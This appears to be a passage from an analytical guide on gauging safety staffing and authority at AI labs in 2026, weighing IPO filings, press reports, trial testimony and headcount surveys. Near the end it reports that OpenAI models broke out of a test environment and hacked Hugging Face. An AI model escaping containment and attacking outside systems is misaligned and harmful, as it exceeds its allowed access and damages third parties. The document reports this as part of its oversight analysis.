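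Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. So somebody at Anthropic was able to delay a training run for a reason other than cost or performance. It could have been a security team with a formal veto, or executives acting on advice they were free to ignore.

The long section on risks is less useful for inferring team structure. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first is that Anthropic's models have behaved in misaligned ways. In the passage on catastrophic risk quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic warns that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who lose money, so a lab would have good reason to include them whatever the size of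 its safety staff.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must file annual reports. It marked itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its S-1. Companies in that category have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file, so Anthropic's first report, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027. It should contain a new headcount, so readers can follow the company's growth from year to year.

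### The labs without a comparable filing

OpenAI has also submitted an S-1, but only confidentially. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reports that the company announced the filing on June 8, 2026, saying it expected the news to leak. OpenAI had not decided when to sell shares, and *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes its statement that some of its plans "are likely easier as a private company". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, reports that by late October observers expected the offering in 2027.

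The headcounts in Alphabet's (Google's parent company) and Meta's annual reports cover the whole company, so even the loss of every safety researcher would barely change them. The most recent figure for OpenAI from a named outlet is The Information's count of more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, which is too old to use as a current total because the company has been growing so fast.

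## Using press reports, leaked memos and court testimony

Unlike most filings and job postings, news stories often show how a lab arranges its safety teams at a given moment, sometimes within days of a change. But the evidence varies widely in quality, even within one story, where a claim from an internal memo can appear next to one from a single unhappy employee.

### How to grade a claim

It is better to grade each claim by how the reporter learned it than to grade whole articles or outlets.

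| Basis of the claim | Strongest on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A memo or chart the reporter saw | Titles and reporting lines on a given date | Managers wrote it for their staff, and the reporter may quote only part of it |
| A named executive or an official statement | Who holds which job | The company chooses the wording and what to leave out |
| Unnamed staff | Changes the company hasn't announced | Readers can't judge what the person was in a position to know |
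| A rewrite of another outlet's story | Pointing to the original | It adds no evidence and sometimes adds errors |

The memo that Wired saw in July 2026 belongs in the top row. It lets outsiders be fairly sure who took charge when OpenAI merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) covers the merger.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* combines three kinds of evidence. It relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, quotes Greg Brockman as saying the restructuring would bring research, safety and model development closer together, and cites an unnamed source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff. Brockman's words are good evidence of how OpenAI explains its reorganization, and the anonymous remark is evidence of one person's view of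 morale, but neither shows that the team closed.

Unnamed sources deserve more weight when the outlet states how many there were and how they knew. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites one source "familiar with the matter" for its account of Brockman's hopes for a new leadership team. That source could be a close colleague of his or someone who heard about it secondhand.

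It also helps to separate the reported events from the headline's description of them. An analyst can use people's profiles and later papers to check a claim that seven of them moved to other teams, but calling their old team "disbanded" is a judgment about what those moves amounted to.

### Tracing a story to its first report

An analyst traces a story by following its links and "according to" phrases back to a reporter who learned the fact directly. When outlets don't link to each other, the analyst can compare publication times and search for an unusual phrase or figure, since rewrites tend to keep it.

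The Financial Times' report on the preparedness team, from mid-August 2026, is a good case to practice on. Seven other outlets relayed it:

- Calcalist
- Constantin, writing for The Next Web
- Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026)
- ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026)
- Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026)
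- The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*
- Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*

All seven reports credit the Financial Times, so they count as one source for the claim that the team closed. OpenAI's denial also counts as one source, because the company sent an identical statement to Engadget, Constantin and ETV Bharat.

An eighth page, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. This entry in a database of AI incidents presents the closure as fact, but its summary is AI-generated, and the page carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Infobae was more careful and put the claim in the conditional.

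Rewrites also differ from the original report. Engadget and Constantin summarized the same report, but Engadget wrote of "staff cuts" while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Calcalist calls Denise Dresser, who was leaving the company, its chief financial officer, but ETV Bharat calls her its chief revenue officer. Adnkronos names three safety teams that had already disappeared, then calls preparedness the third to disappear in two years. When the original is behind a paywall, comparing several rewrites is a reasonable way to guess what it contained, because a detail found in only one may be a mistake.

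### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI set up the team in October 2023, according to Infobae. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026, was its last known head.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

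| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI's side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles cyber and biological risks? | Senior staff, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject | Agreed |
| Does Scandinaro still head the team? | No, he now works on self-improving AI | No, according to Engadget's understanding | Agreed |
| To whom do the leaders report? | Not given | Saachi Jain | OpenAI's word only |
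| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes | Disputed |

The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest, and both could fit the same organization chart. Constantin notes that the division of work by subject is not in dispute. The disagreement could come down to what counts as a team. If a team needs its own manager, the preparedness team may well have ended, since OpenAI named no replacement for Scandinaro and the first manager the subject leaders share appears to be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety. The team may still exist if sharing a name, a budget and regular meetings is enough.

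Some of the apparent evidence for OpenAI's side is weak. Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and wrote that Scandinaro's move was the only change to the team, but its only stated source was OpenAI's reply. Other outlets also changed their headlines because of that reply. Constantin admits that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but this has no bearing on whether the Financial Times was right. As of August 18, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

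The opposing case also has gaps. Calcalist, Engadget and ETV Bharat don't explain how the Financial Times learned of the closure. Its source could have been a memo or one employee who saw the change as a closure, and these would deserve very different grades. Brockman's remark about integration might also have concerned the wider July reorganization. Anyone who relies on the Financial Times report should check the original for its sourcing.

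The best evidence would be a list of the people who reported to Scandinaro in June, with each person's team and manager in September. If most had been split up under different managers, the Financial Times would be right in substance, whatever OpenAI calls the group now, but if they still worked together and only their manager had changed, OpenAI would be right. An internal directory or the memo that announced the change would be almost as useful. A job posting from after July for a role on the preparedness team would support OpenAI's account, though a recruiter might have copied the text from an older posting.

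Later reporting hasn't settled the matter. In September OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, so someone was still doing such assessments. In October Aleksander Madry, who once led the team, returned to OpenAI, and Infobae described preparedness in the present tense as the area that evaluates such risks. This is thin evidence, because the sentence is background in a story about Madry and OpenAI isn't quoted on the point. The posts collected in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) show that Madry will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace and implications of AI progress, but they don't mention him taking over the old team.

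An analyst can still enter the case in a table. The row on structure should list the team's existence after July 2026 as disputed. The narrow safety count doesn't need to change, because people who tested models for dangerous capabilities in June and were still doing so in September belong in it no matter who manages them.

### Three safety teams that OpenAI closed

The closures of three other teams are not in dispute.

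| Team | Formed | Closed | Where its people went | Official description of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both leaders left; remaining staff joined other research teams | Closer integration with research |
| AGI readiness | No clear public date | October 2024 | Its leader left; the others joined other teams | None known; its leader announced it |
| Mission alignment | September 2024 | January or February 2026 | Its leader became chief futurist; the others took other roles | Routine reorganization |

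OpenAI gave the superalignment team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and Leike said in a 2023 interview that it had about 20 people. After both resigned, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

OpenAI's AGI readiness team advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns* (2024) reported on October 24 that the team was closing as its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that the team's economic researchers would move under OpenAI's chief economist, the remaining members would join other teams, and some projects would go to the mission alignment team, then a month old.

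Altman announced the mission alignment team on September 25, 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the team's closure and said that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. (The author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) OpenAI then confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. This confirmation makes the evidence much stronger than in the preparedness case.

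But it is less clear what the team did. OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. TechCrunch described it as working to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values. According to a copy of its article, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, TechCrunch took this description from OpenAI's alignment research blog and a job posting for its alignment team. The reporter probably confused two teams with similar names, since Zico Kolter still described an alignment team when he testified in the Musk trial. An analyst who followed TechCrunch would remove seven people from the narrow safety count, but by OpenAI's description they probably never belonged in it.

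When a team is disbanded, its work often continues elsewhere, as Kolter said of superalignment and AGI readiness. OpenAI said the former mission alignment staff were doing similar work in new roles, which it didn't disclose. But work can be dropped in these moves. Any project that passed from AGI readiness to mission alignment needed a new team about 16 months later, and no public record shows whether it got one.

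A team can also keep its name while its work suffers. OpenAI had promised superalignment work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was getting harder. An organization chart from those months would have shown a well-known safety team with two senior leaders. Someone tracking the lab's safety work would have learned more from the team's people and resources than from its name.

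For the same reason, a tally of disbanded teams is a poor measure of lost safety work. It counts a research group of about 20 the same as a group of seven that mostly explained the company's mission.

### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed its mission by becoming a for-profit business. He lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), but the trial produced useful statements about safety at the company, including Kolter's figure of about 200 people and Rosie Campbell's account of a release in India.

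A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but a spokesperson who misleads a reporter ordinarily doesn't. The other side's lawyers can also question the witness, and may reveal that a date is vague or that the witness heard a fact secondhand. But lawyers focus on points that could affect the outcome. The case was about OpenAI's mission and corporate form, so neither side had much reason to ask Kolter whether his total included people who spent only part of their time on safety.

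Exhibits are often better evidence than testimony because they can include emails, memos and board papers that people wrote at the time, usually without expecting outsiders to read them. A 2023 email listing a team's members is more reliable than a witness's memory of the team in 2026. Lawyers choose which documents to introduce, though, and judges sometimes seal parts of them.

The value of testimony also depends on who called the witness and when that person last saw the company from the inside. Campbell, one of Musk's witnesses, had left OpenAI in late 2024, so her testimony is good evidence of events she saw, but not of how the safety teams were organized in 2026. Kolter, a board member, had more recent information, but directors learn about staffing largely from managers, and he has an interest in how the company's safety work looks.

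Most people know the testimony from live blogs, where reporters paraphrase witnesses as they speak and can easily drop a qualification such as "roughly" or "at the time". The official transcript is a much better source for a number or a team name, and US federal courts generally put transcripts online 90 days after they are filed.

A court can reject a claim against a company without ruling on how the company organized its staff, so Musk's defeat doesn't show that his witnesses were wrong about OpenAI's teams.

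### The Information's organization charts

The Information's charts are the closest thing to a published map of who runs a lab. In late 2023 The Information described its chart of Anthropic, which then had 300 employees, as documenting "the people running" the company. The charts therefore show leaders, and they cover a smaller share of a company's staff as it grows. At OpenAI, 30 leaders would have been about 4% of the staff in late 2023 but were about 1% two years later.

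A chart like this can show that a lab has a head of safety and who that person reports to. It doesn't show how many people work under each leader, so one name could stand for a team of five or 150. Its reporting lines also hide shared responsibilities. Because the charts are for subscribers, most readers see only what other outlets repeat.

Org charts also go out of date quickly. The Information has since reported that Altman was handing over direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and of security to Brockman. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, the source used here, is a rewrite of that report, so an analyst should check it against the original. If it is accurate, the reporting line for safety on the 2025 chart was wrong even before OpenAI reorganized again in July 2026.

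### Who talks to reporters, and what companies tell them

People who leave a lab over its safety record have a strong reason to speak publicly, while those who stay or leave satisfied seldom write about their experience. If four members of a 40-person team quit in protest and the other 36 keep quiet, outsiders will have four accounts, all critical. Those accounts may be accurate, but they show little about how common the view is within the team.

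Critics also differ in how much they saw. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose claim that OpenAI was marginalizing safety staff appeared in Fortune, also said that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. His remark that it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power is a former employee's impression, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

David Robinson was closer to the work he criticized. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He is a strong source on how OpenAI produced those reports. His broader argument that the company's culture is broken is an informed opinion and can't be used to estimate headcount. Mint's coverage of his resignation,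 *No place to grow artificial minds*, adds a small detail about structure by placing him on the safety systems team.

Fear and legal agreements keep other people out of the record. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their shares, so silence from people who left in those years doesn't show that they were satisfied. The firing of three safety researchers in 2026 probably also discouraged current staff from speaking. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that it fired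 them for raising safety concerns.

Outside evaluators won't fully make up for the silence of current and former staff. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. A formal attestation about who does what would be stronger evidence than a press statement, though OpenAI would decide which attestations to give.

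Company statements tend to present reorganizations favorably. OpenAI has described changes to its safety teams as integration, streamlining or routine reorganization, terms that could equally describe an improvement or a cut. It was also preparing to sell shares in 2026, and a story about a disbanded safety team could put off investors. In its August denial, OpenAI did not say how many people were on the preparedness team, whether any had moved, or who had taken over from Scandinaro.

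Yet the same denial named the executive who oversees this work, and Constantin points out that OpenAI had not done so before. Specific names and titles are usually the most useful part of a company statement, because employees would notice if they were false and could tell a reporter.

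## Estimating how many people work on safety

Published estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. They cover different kinds of work, use different units, and were made up to 21 months apart, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The oldest estimate comes from Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), the Fortune article in which Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI was marginalizing its AGI safety staff. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the whole AI safety field, organization by organization. For a Bloomberg column of March 18, 2026, Olson had the business intelligence firm Glass.ai count the safety staff at four labs. Mint carries the full column under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Zico Kolter gave his figure at the Musk trial in May 2026.

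| Who counted | Date | Result | Unit | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2024 | OpenAI about 16, down from about 30 | People | Long-term safety of AGI |
| Stephen McAleese | 2025 | OpenAI 15, Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 | FTEs | Technical safety research |
| Glass.ai | March 2026 | 373 at four labs, including 119 at Anthropic | People, described as full time | Making AI safe and trustworthy |
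| Zico Kolter | May 2026 | OpenAI about 200 | Unclear | All of OpenAI's safety groups |

### Kokotajlo's count of AGI safety staff

Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety issues, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He knew the group well but had resigned in April, so he probably learned of the later departures from friends at the company or from public announcements.

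His figure of 16 is the number of people who remained from an earlier group. It may leave out people OpenAI hired for the same work after he left, so the total in August may have been higher.

Goldman names ten people who had left, including John Schulman, the overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment on GPT-4. An analyst going by role titles could easily have omitted him from a narrow count of safety staff.

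Goldman notes that other OpenAI employees worked on the safety of the company's current models, and four months later OpenAI credited about 70 people with safety work on o1. It therefore does not follow that OpenAI had lost nearly half of all its safety staff.

### McAleese's survey of the field

McAleese (not the Nat McAleese who worked on the Sparrow paper) listed AI safety organizations and estimated the number of full-time equivalents working on safety at each. His table for technical work has 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 5 at Meta, out of about 600 worldwide. A separate table for governance and other non-technical work has 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic isn't in the second table, and xAI isn't in either.

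For each organization, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. At the labs, he counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. This scope is close to that of the narrow safety count, though it's unclear whether he included OpenAI's preparedness evaluators.

Several readers thought McAleese's figures for the labs were too low. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both companies because they had been growing rapidly. He also acknowledged that a lab might have many people who work on safety only some of the time, and that together they could add up to a significant number of full-time equivalents.

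Another reader compared the survey with McAleese's 2022 version and noticed that his estimates for past years had risen. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but he now put the number above 100. The reader suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field all along and was probably still missing some. The reader thought the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, judging by the past revisions.

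McAleese also attributed the change to adding more organizations, which partly supports the reader's point, and to simplifying his model. The 2022 version assumed that an organization began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size, while the 2025 version assumes it had its current size from the year it was founded. Because the simpler model raises the estimates for earlier years even if no additional safety workers are found, a correction of 50% to 100% is probably too large.

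The simpler model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in every year since 2010. McAleese reports that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, but in his model all of that growth comes from new organizations, so an analyst can't use the rate to project OpenAI's 15 FTEs to a later date.

His figures for non-technical work are even rougher. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* included Google DeepMind but no other frontier lab. McAleese said he would add more, and that he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff focused on AI safety.

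McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI is very close to the 16 that Kokotajlo gave a year earlier. This is only weak confirmation, because Kokotajlo's figure had been published in Fortune and could have influenced McAleese's guess. The two figures also differ in scope. Kokotajlo, himself a governance researcher, counted people working on "issues related to AGI safety", which may include work that McAleese put in his non-technical table.

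### Glass.ai's search of the web

Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London firm, after the labs declined to give her staffing figures. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The count is broad because it includes work on aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis.

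Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly. According to Olson's column in Mint, it looked at people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which usually pay outsiders to find flaws. Many bounty participants would not be employees, and few would work full time for one lab, so including them would make the count too high. But a web search misses people who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson thinks the analysis probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

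OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told her that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was embedded across all its key teams. This may well be true, since someone who filters training data or protects a model from theft could reasonably describe their job as reducing those risks. But the company had an interest in a higher number and could have supported its objection by publishing its own count.

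Glass.ai's 119 for Anthropic is about three times McAleese's 40, but growth explains part of the difference. Anthropic's registration statement gives its workforce as about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 3,100 employees when Olson's column appeared, about twice as many as in the middle of 2025. If safety research grew at the same pace, McAleese's 40 would have become about 80. Glass.ai's broader definition could easily account for the other 40 or so.

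### Kolter's figure and the missing second source

Kolter is a director of OpenAI, so he probably got his figure of about 200 from its managers. Glass.ai worked from public sources, so its count for OpenAI would be a useful check on his. But Olson's column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic.

Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total of 373 leaves 254 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If Google DeepMind had about as many safety staff as Anthropic and xAI had a handful, Glass.ai must have found about 130 at OpenAI. It could have found 200 there only if the other two labs had 54 combined. Glass.ai's total is therefore compatible with Kolter's figure but doesn't confirm it.

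Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives roughly 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Neither number is in the column as Mint published it, and Mentat doesn't say who reported them. The 200 figure could have come from OpenAI, or even from Kolter's testimony if Mentat revised the page after the trial, so an analyst should not count it as a second source.

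### From 15 to 200

Much of the difference between McAleese's figure for OpenAI and Kolter's comes from the kinds of work they include. The Verge Today lists the groups that Kolter described, and the table sorts them by the definitions used here.

| Group | Safety count | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Narrow | Some of the work may be ordinary post-training |
| Preparedness | Narrow | It may be part of safety systems, where OpenAI placed the job of its head |
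| Safety systems | Partly narrow, partly broad only | The split between evaluations and guardrails is unknown |
| Model policy | Broad only | Some of its staff do research |
| Investigations | Broad only | Some staff may do communications |

OpenAI's model policy team shows how much a classification can depend on a team's name. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* calls it a research team. Andrea Vallone, who founded it, led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health struggles. This was safety research, but it concerned policy for model behavior, so she belonged only in the broad count. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, and an analyst who classifies people by team name would move her to the narrow count even if her work had hardly changed.

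A broad count can also include people who do no technical work. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an opening on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team for someone to help communicate the company's safety efforts. A count of everyone on that team would include that person.

Growth also affects the estimate. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gives a figure of about 4,500 for March 2026. Intelligibberish is an anonymous blog and a weak source, but its figure is consistent with a Financial Times report, relayed by MetaSignal Daily's *Daily AI News* (2026), that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year. If growth continued at the pace of those four months, the company would have roughly doubled between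 autumn 2025 and May 2026.

The next table starts from McAleese's 15 and adds an allowance for each known difference. It is based partly on two generous assumptions: that technical safety staff doubled along with the company, and that the field has 50% to 100% more people than McAleese's total, as has been suggested. The last two additions come from the o1 credits.

| Step | People added | Running total |
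|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate for 2025 | | 15 |
| Growth to May 2026 | 15 | 30 |
| People the survey missed | 15 to 30 | 45 to 60 |
| Preparedness evaluators | 17 | 62 to 77 |
| Safety infrastructure staff and organizers of external red teaming | 20 | 82 to 97 |
| Unexplained | 103 to 118 | 200 |

These steps account for less than half of the gap of 185, but the o1 credits date from December 2024. If that group of 37 had also doubled by May 2026, the unexplained part would shrink to between 66 and 81. Most of the remaining people presumably worked on guardrails, model policy or investigations. Others may have spent only part of their time on safety, since McAleese estimated FTEs and Kolter may have been counting everyone involved.

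Both figures can be defensible, although McAleese's 15 is probably too low even for the work he meant to count, since OpenAI had already credited 14 people under "Safety Research" for one model, o1. His figure is still a better starting point than Kolter's for estimating how many researchers study the control of future AI systems. Kolter's is much closer to the number of people who protect current products in any way.

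### What a share of the workforce measures

Olson compares Glass.ai's 373 people with an estimated workforce of more than 11,000 at the four labs, or about 3.4%. This percentage is a useful rough guide to the share of payroll the labs spend on safety, but a poor way to track safety work over time, because it also changes whenever a lab hires for anything else.

If OpenAI had 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, they made up 4.4% of the company. If it then reached its target of 8,000 employees with the same number of safety staff, their share would fall to 2.5%, and OpenAI would need 156 more to get back to 4.4%. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up a growing share of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the year to March 2026, so a fall of this kind is quite likely.

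Whether the fall would matter depends on the kind of safety work. Hiring 1,000 salespeople doesn't give an alignment researcher more to do, but it does bring in customers, and more customers usually mean more misuse to investigate and more products to protect. If the business doubles while the safety staff stays at 200, a broadly defined staff could easily become overstretched, whereas a narrowly defined one might be unaffected.

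The headcount used as the denominator can also be wrong. Intelligibberish says that Anthropic had about 1,500 employees by March 2026, which would make Glass.ai's 119 people 7.9% of the company. The registration statement implies a headcount of about 3,100, which would lower the share to 3.8%. The lower headcount was probably out of date, since Anthropic would have passed 1,500 employees around June 2025 if it grew at a steady rate.

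The best denominator for comparing safety research with other research would be the number of research staff, which the labs don't publish. According to Anthropic's workforce figures, though, technical employees made up 61% of its staff in 2025 and 56% a year later. That implies between 1,700 and 1,900 technical employees in March 2026, and 119 would be between 6% and 7% of them. This percentage is rough because some of the 119 were probably not technical employees, but it wouldn't change if Anthropic hired more salespeople.

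Even an accurate figure for the share of staff who work on safety doesn't show how much they achieve. Olson writes in Mint that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for the model, and that a core team of roughly a dozen of DeepMind's 4,000 or so employees did most of its work on protein folding. She presents these as cases where a company got a lot of public attention for work that few of its people did. But the protein work earned Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize, so a very small team can evidently produce some of a lab's most important results.

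### A worked range for OpenAI

An analyst can use these counts to estimate how many people at OpenAI worked mainly on research on alignment, interpretability or dangerous capabilities in mid-May 2026. This is the narrow safety count, measured in people rather than FTEs.

The o1 credits are a reasonable basis for the low end. They list 31 people under safety research and preparedness evaluations, 24 of whom have no credit for building the model. Rounding up gives 25, which is cautious because it assumes that OpenAI's narrow safety staff didn't grow over 17 months in which the company expanded quickly.

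For a high estimate, the analyst can start from Kolter's 200 and subtract the model policy and investigations teams. Their sizes are unknown, but if they had 50 people in total, 150 would be left. Using that figure means counting everyone in safety systems as a researcher, although Kolter said the team also works on guardrails.

Two calculations suggest where in this range the answer probably lies. Adjusting McAleese's figure of 15 for growth and missing people gives 45 to 60, or 62 to 77 with the preparedness evaluators included. The second calculation starts from Kolter's total of 200. In the o1 safety credits, 31 of the 70 name entries were for safety research or preparedness, and the same proportion of 200 people would be about 90. This is probably a little high, because the o1 page had no headings for model policy or investigations, which makes research look like a larger part of safety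 work than it was.

The narrow safety count for OpenAI in mid-May 2026 was therefore probably between 25 and 150 people (about 80% confidence), and most likely between 45 and 90 (a little over 50%). These percentages are judgments, because none of the counts is a random sample from which a margin of error could be calculated.

Safety systems is the main reason the range is so wide. Knowing how many of its members work on evaluations for dangerous capabilities would narrow the estimate more than another figure for OpenAI's total safety staff would.

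The range would need adjusting for a later date because of turnover and because OpenAI merged safety with research in July. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* discusses the October departures of David Robinson, who belonged only in the broad count, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired. Those three would be a fifth of the safety staff if McAleese's figure of 15 were still right, but losing them would barely change a range of 45 to 90.

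## Judging how much authority safety work has

OpenAI probably had between 45 and 90 safety researchers in May 2026, but that headcount doesn't show whether any of them could stop a launch. One officer who must approve a release has more authority than 200 people whose advice the chief executive can ignore. A safety team can also grow without gaining authority. In a July 2026 memo quoted by PYMNTS, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened. A lab releasing models faster needs more testers just to keep up, and hiring them wouldn't give anyone more say over release dates.

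Four other kinds of evidence are more useful:

- the reporting line above the safety staff
- their decision rights in writing
- the resources they control, especially computing power
- what happened when they objected

Outsiders can often learn of a new reporting line within days, but it shows only who could overrule the safety staff. Cases where safety staff objected are much harder to find, but they come closest to showing who has power in practice. A lab can do well on one test and badly on another, so it is best to score each test separately.

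### The reporting line

Chen's memo describes the best-documented change to a safety reporting line at any lab. The memo followed the resignation of Johannes Heidecke, whose departure Wired reported on July 10, 2026. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

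Under the new arrangement, OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and Chen gave her a new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Glaese presumably reports to Chen, although published accounts of the memo don't say so. If Heidecke had reported directly to Chen, the change added a manager between the head of safety systems and the executive in charge of building models.

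Chen argued that safety work should be part of model development and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This makes sense because by the time a model reaches final review, the lab has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date. A safety researcher who helps plan the training run can ask for different data or an extra test while changes are still easy to make. Much alignment research also happens through post-training, so separating alignment from post-training could leave alignment researchers without access to the models they need to change.

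Critics countered, in The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. An executive who answers for both the research schedule and safety has to settle conflicts between them herself, and the rest of the company may never hear about them. Staff who think she chose wrongly have to appeal to her superiors, even though she influences their pay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* also sets out both arguments and adds that OpenAI lost Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, within weeks of losing Heidecke.

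OpenAI had already made the case for integration in 2024, when it said it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to strengthen collaboration. The Next Web counts the July 2026 change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put safety under a research lead. Yet Chen's memo describes the coordination challenges around safety as bigger than ever. The earlier integration may have failed, or it may have worked and faster releases then created new problems.

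A lab can combine the two arrangements. US rules for the largest banks require the chief risk officer to report both to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board, so the officer works with management every day but can go to the committee when management won't listen. OpenAI has a board committee that could serve the same purpose. It isn't public whether Jain or Glaese can take a disagreement to that committee without Chen's approval.

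Chen's case would look stronger if OpenAI published dated examples of safety staff changing a training run before it began, or if testers started working on early versions of models instead of near-final ones. The critics' case would look stronger if a former employee showed that Glaese had let a launch go ahead over a written objection from Jain's teams, or if the time for testing before releases kept shrinking.

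The early evidence is mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules after its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Supporters of integration would hope for this, since she could impose the rule on research teams directly. But it came a month after a public disaster, when few colleagues would have argued against her. Also in August, Axios, citing Wired, described the reorganization of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models as messy. This is weak evidence either way, because most reorganizations are messy for a while.

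### Written decision rights

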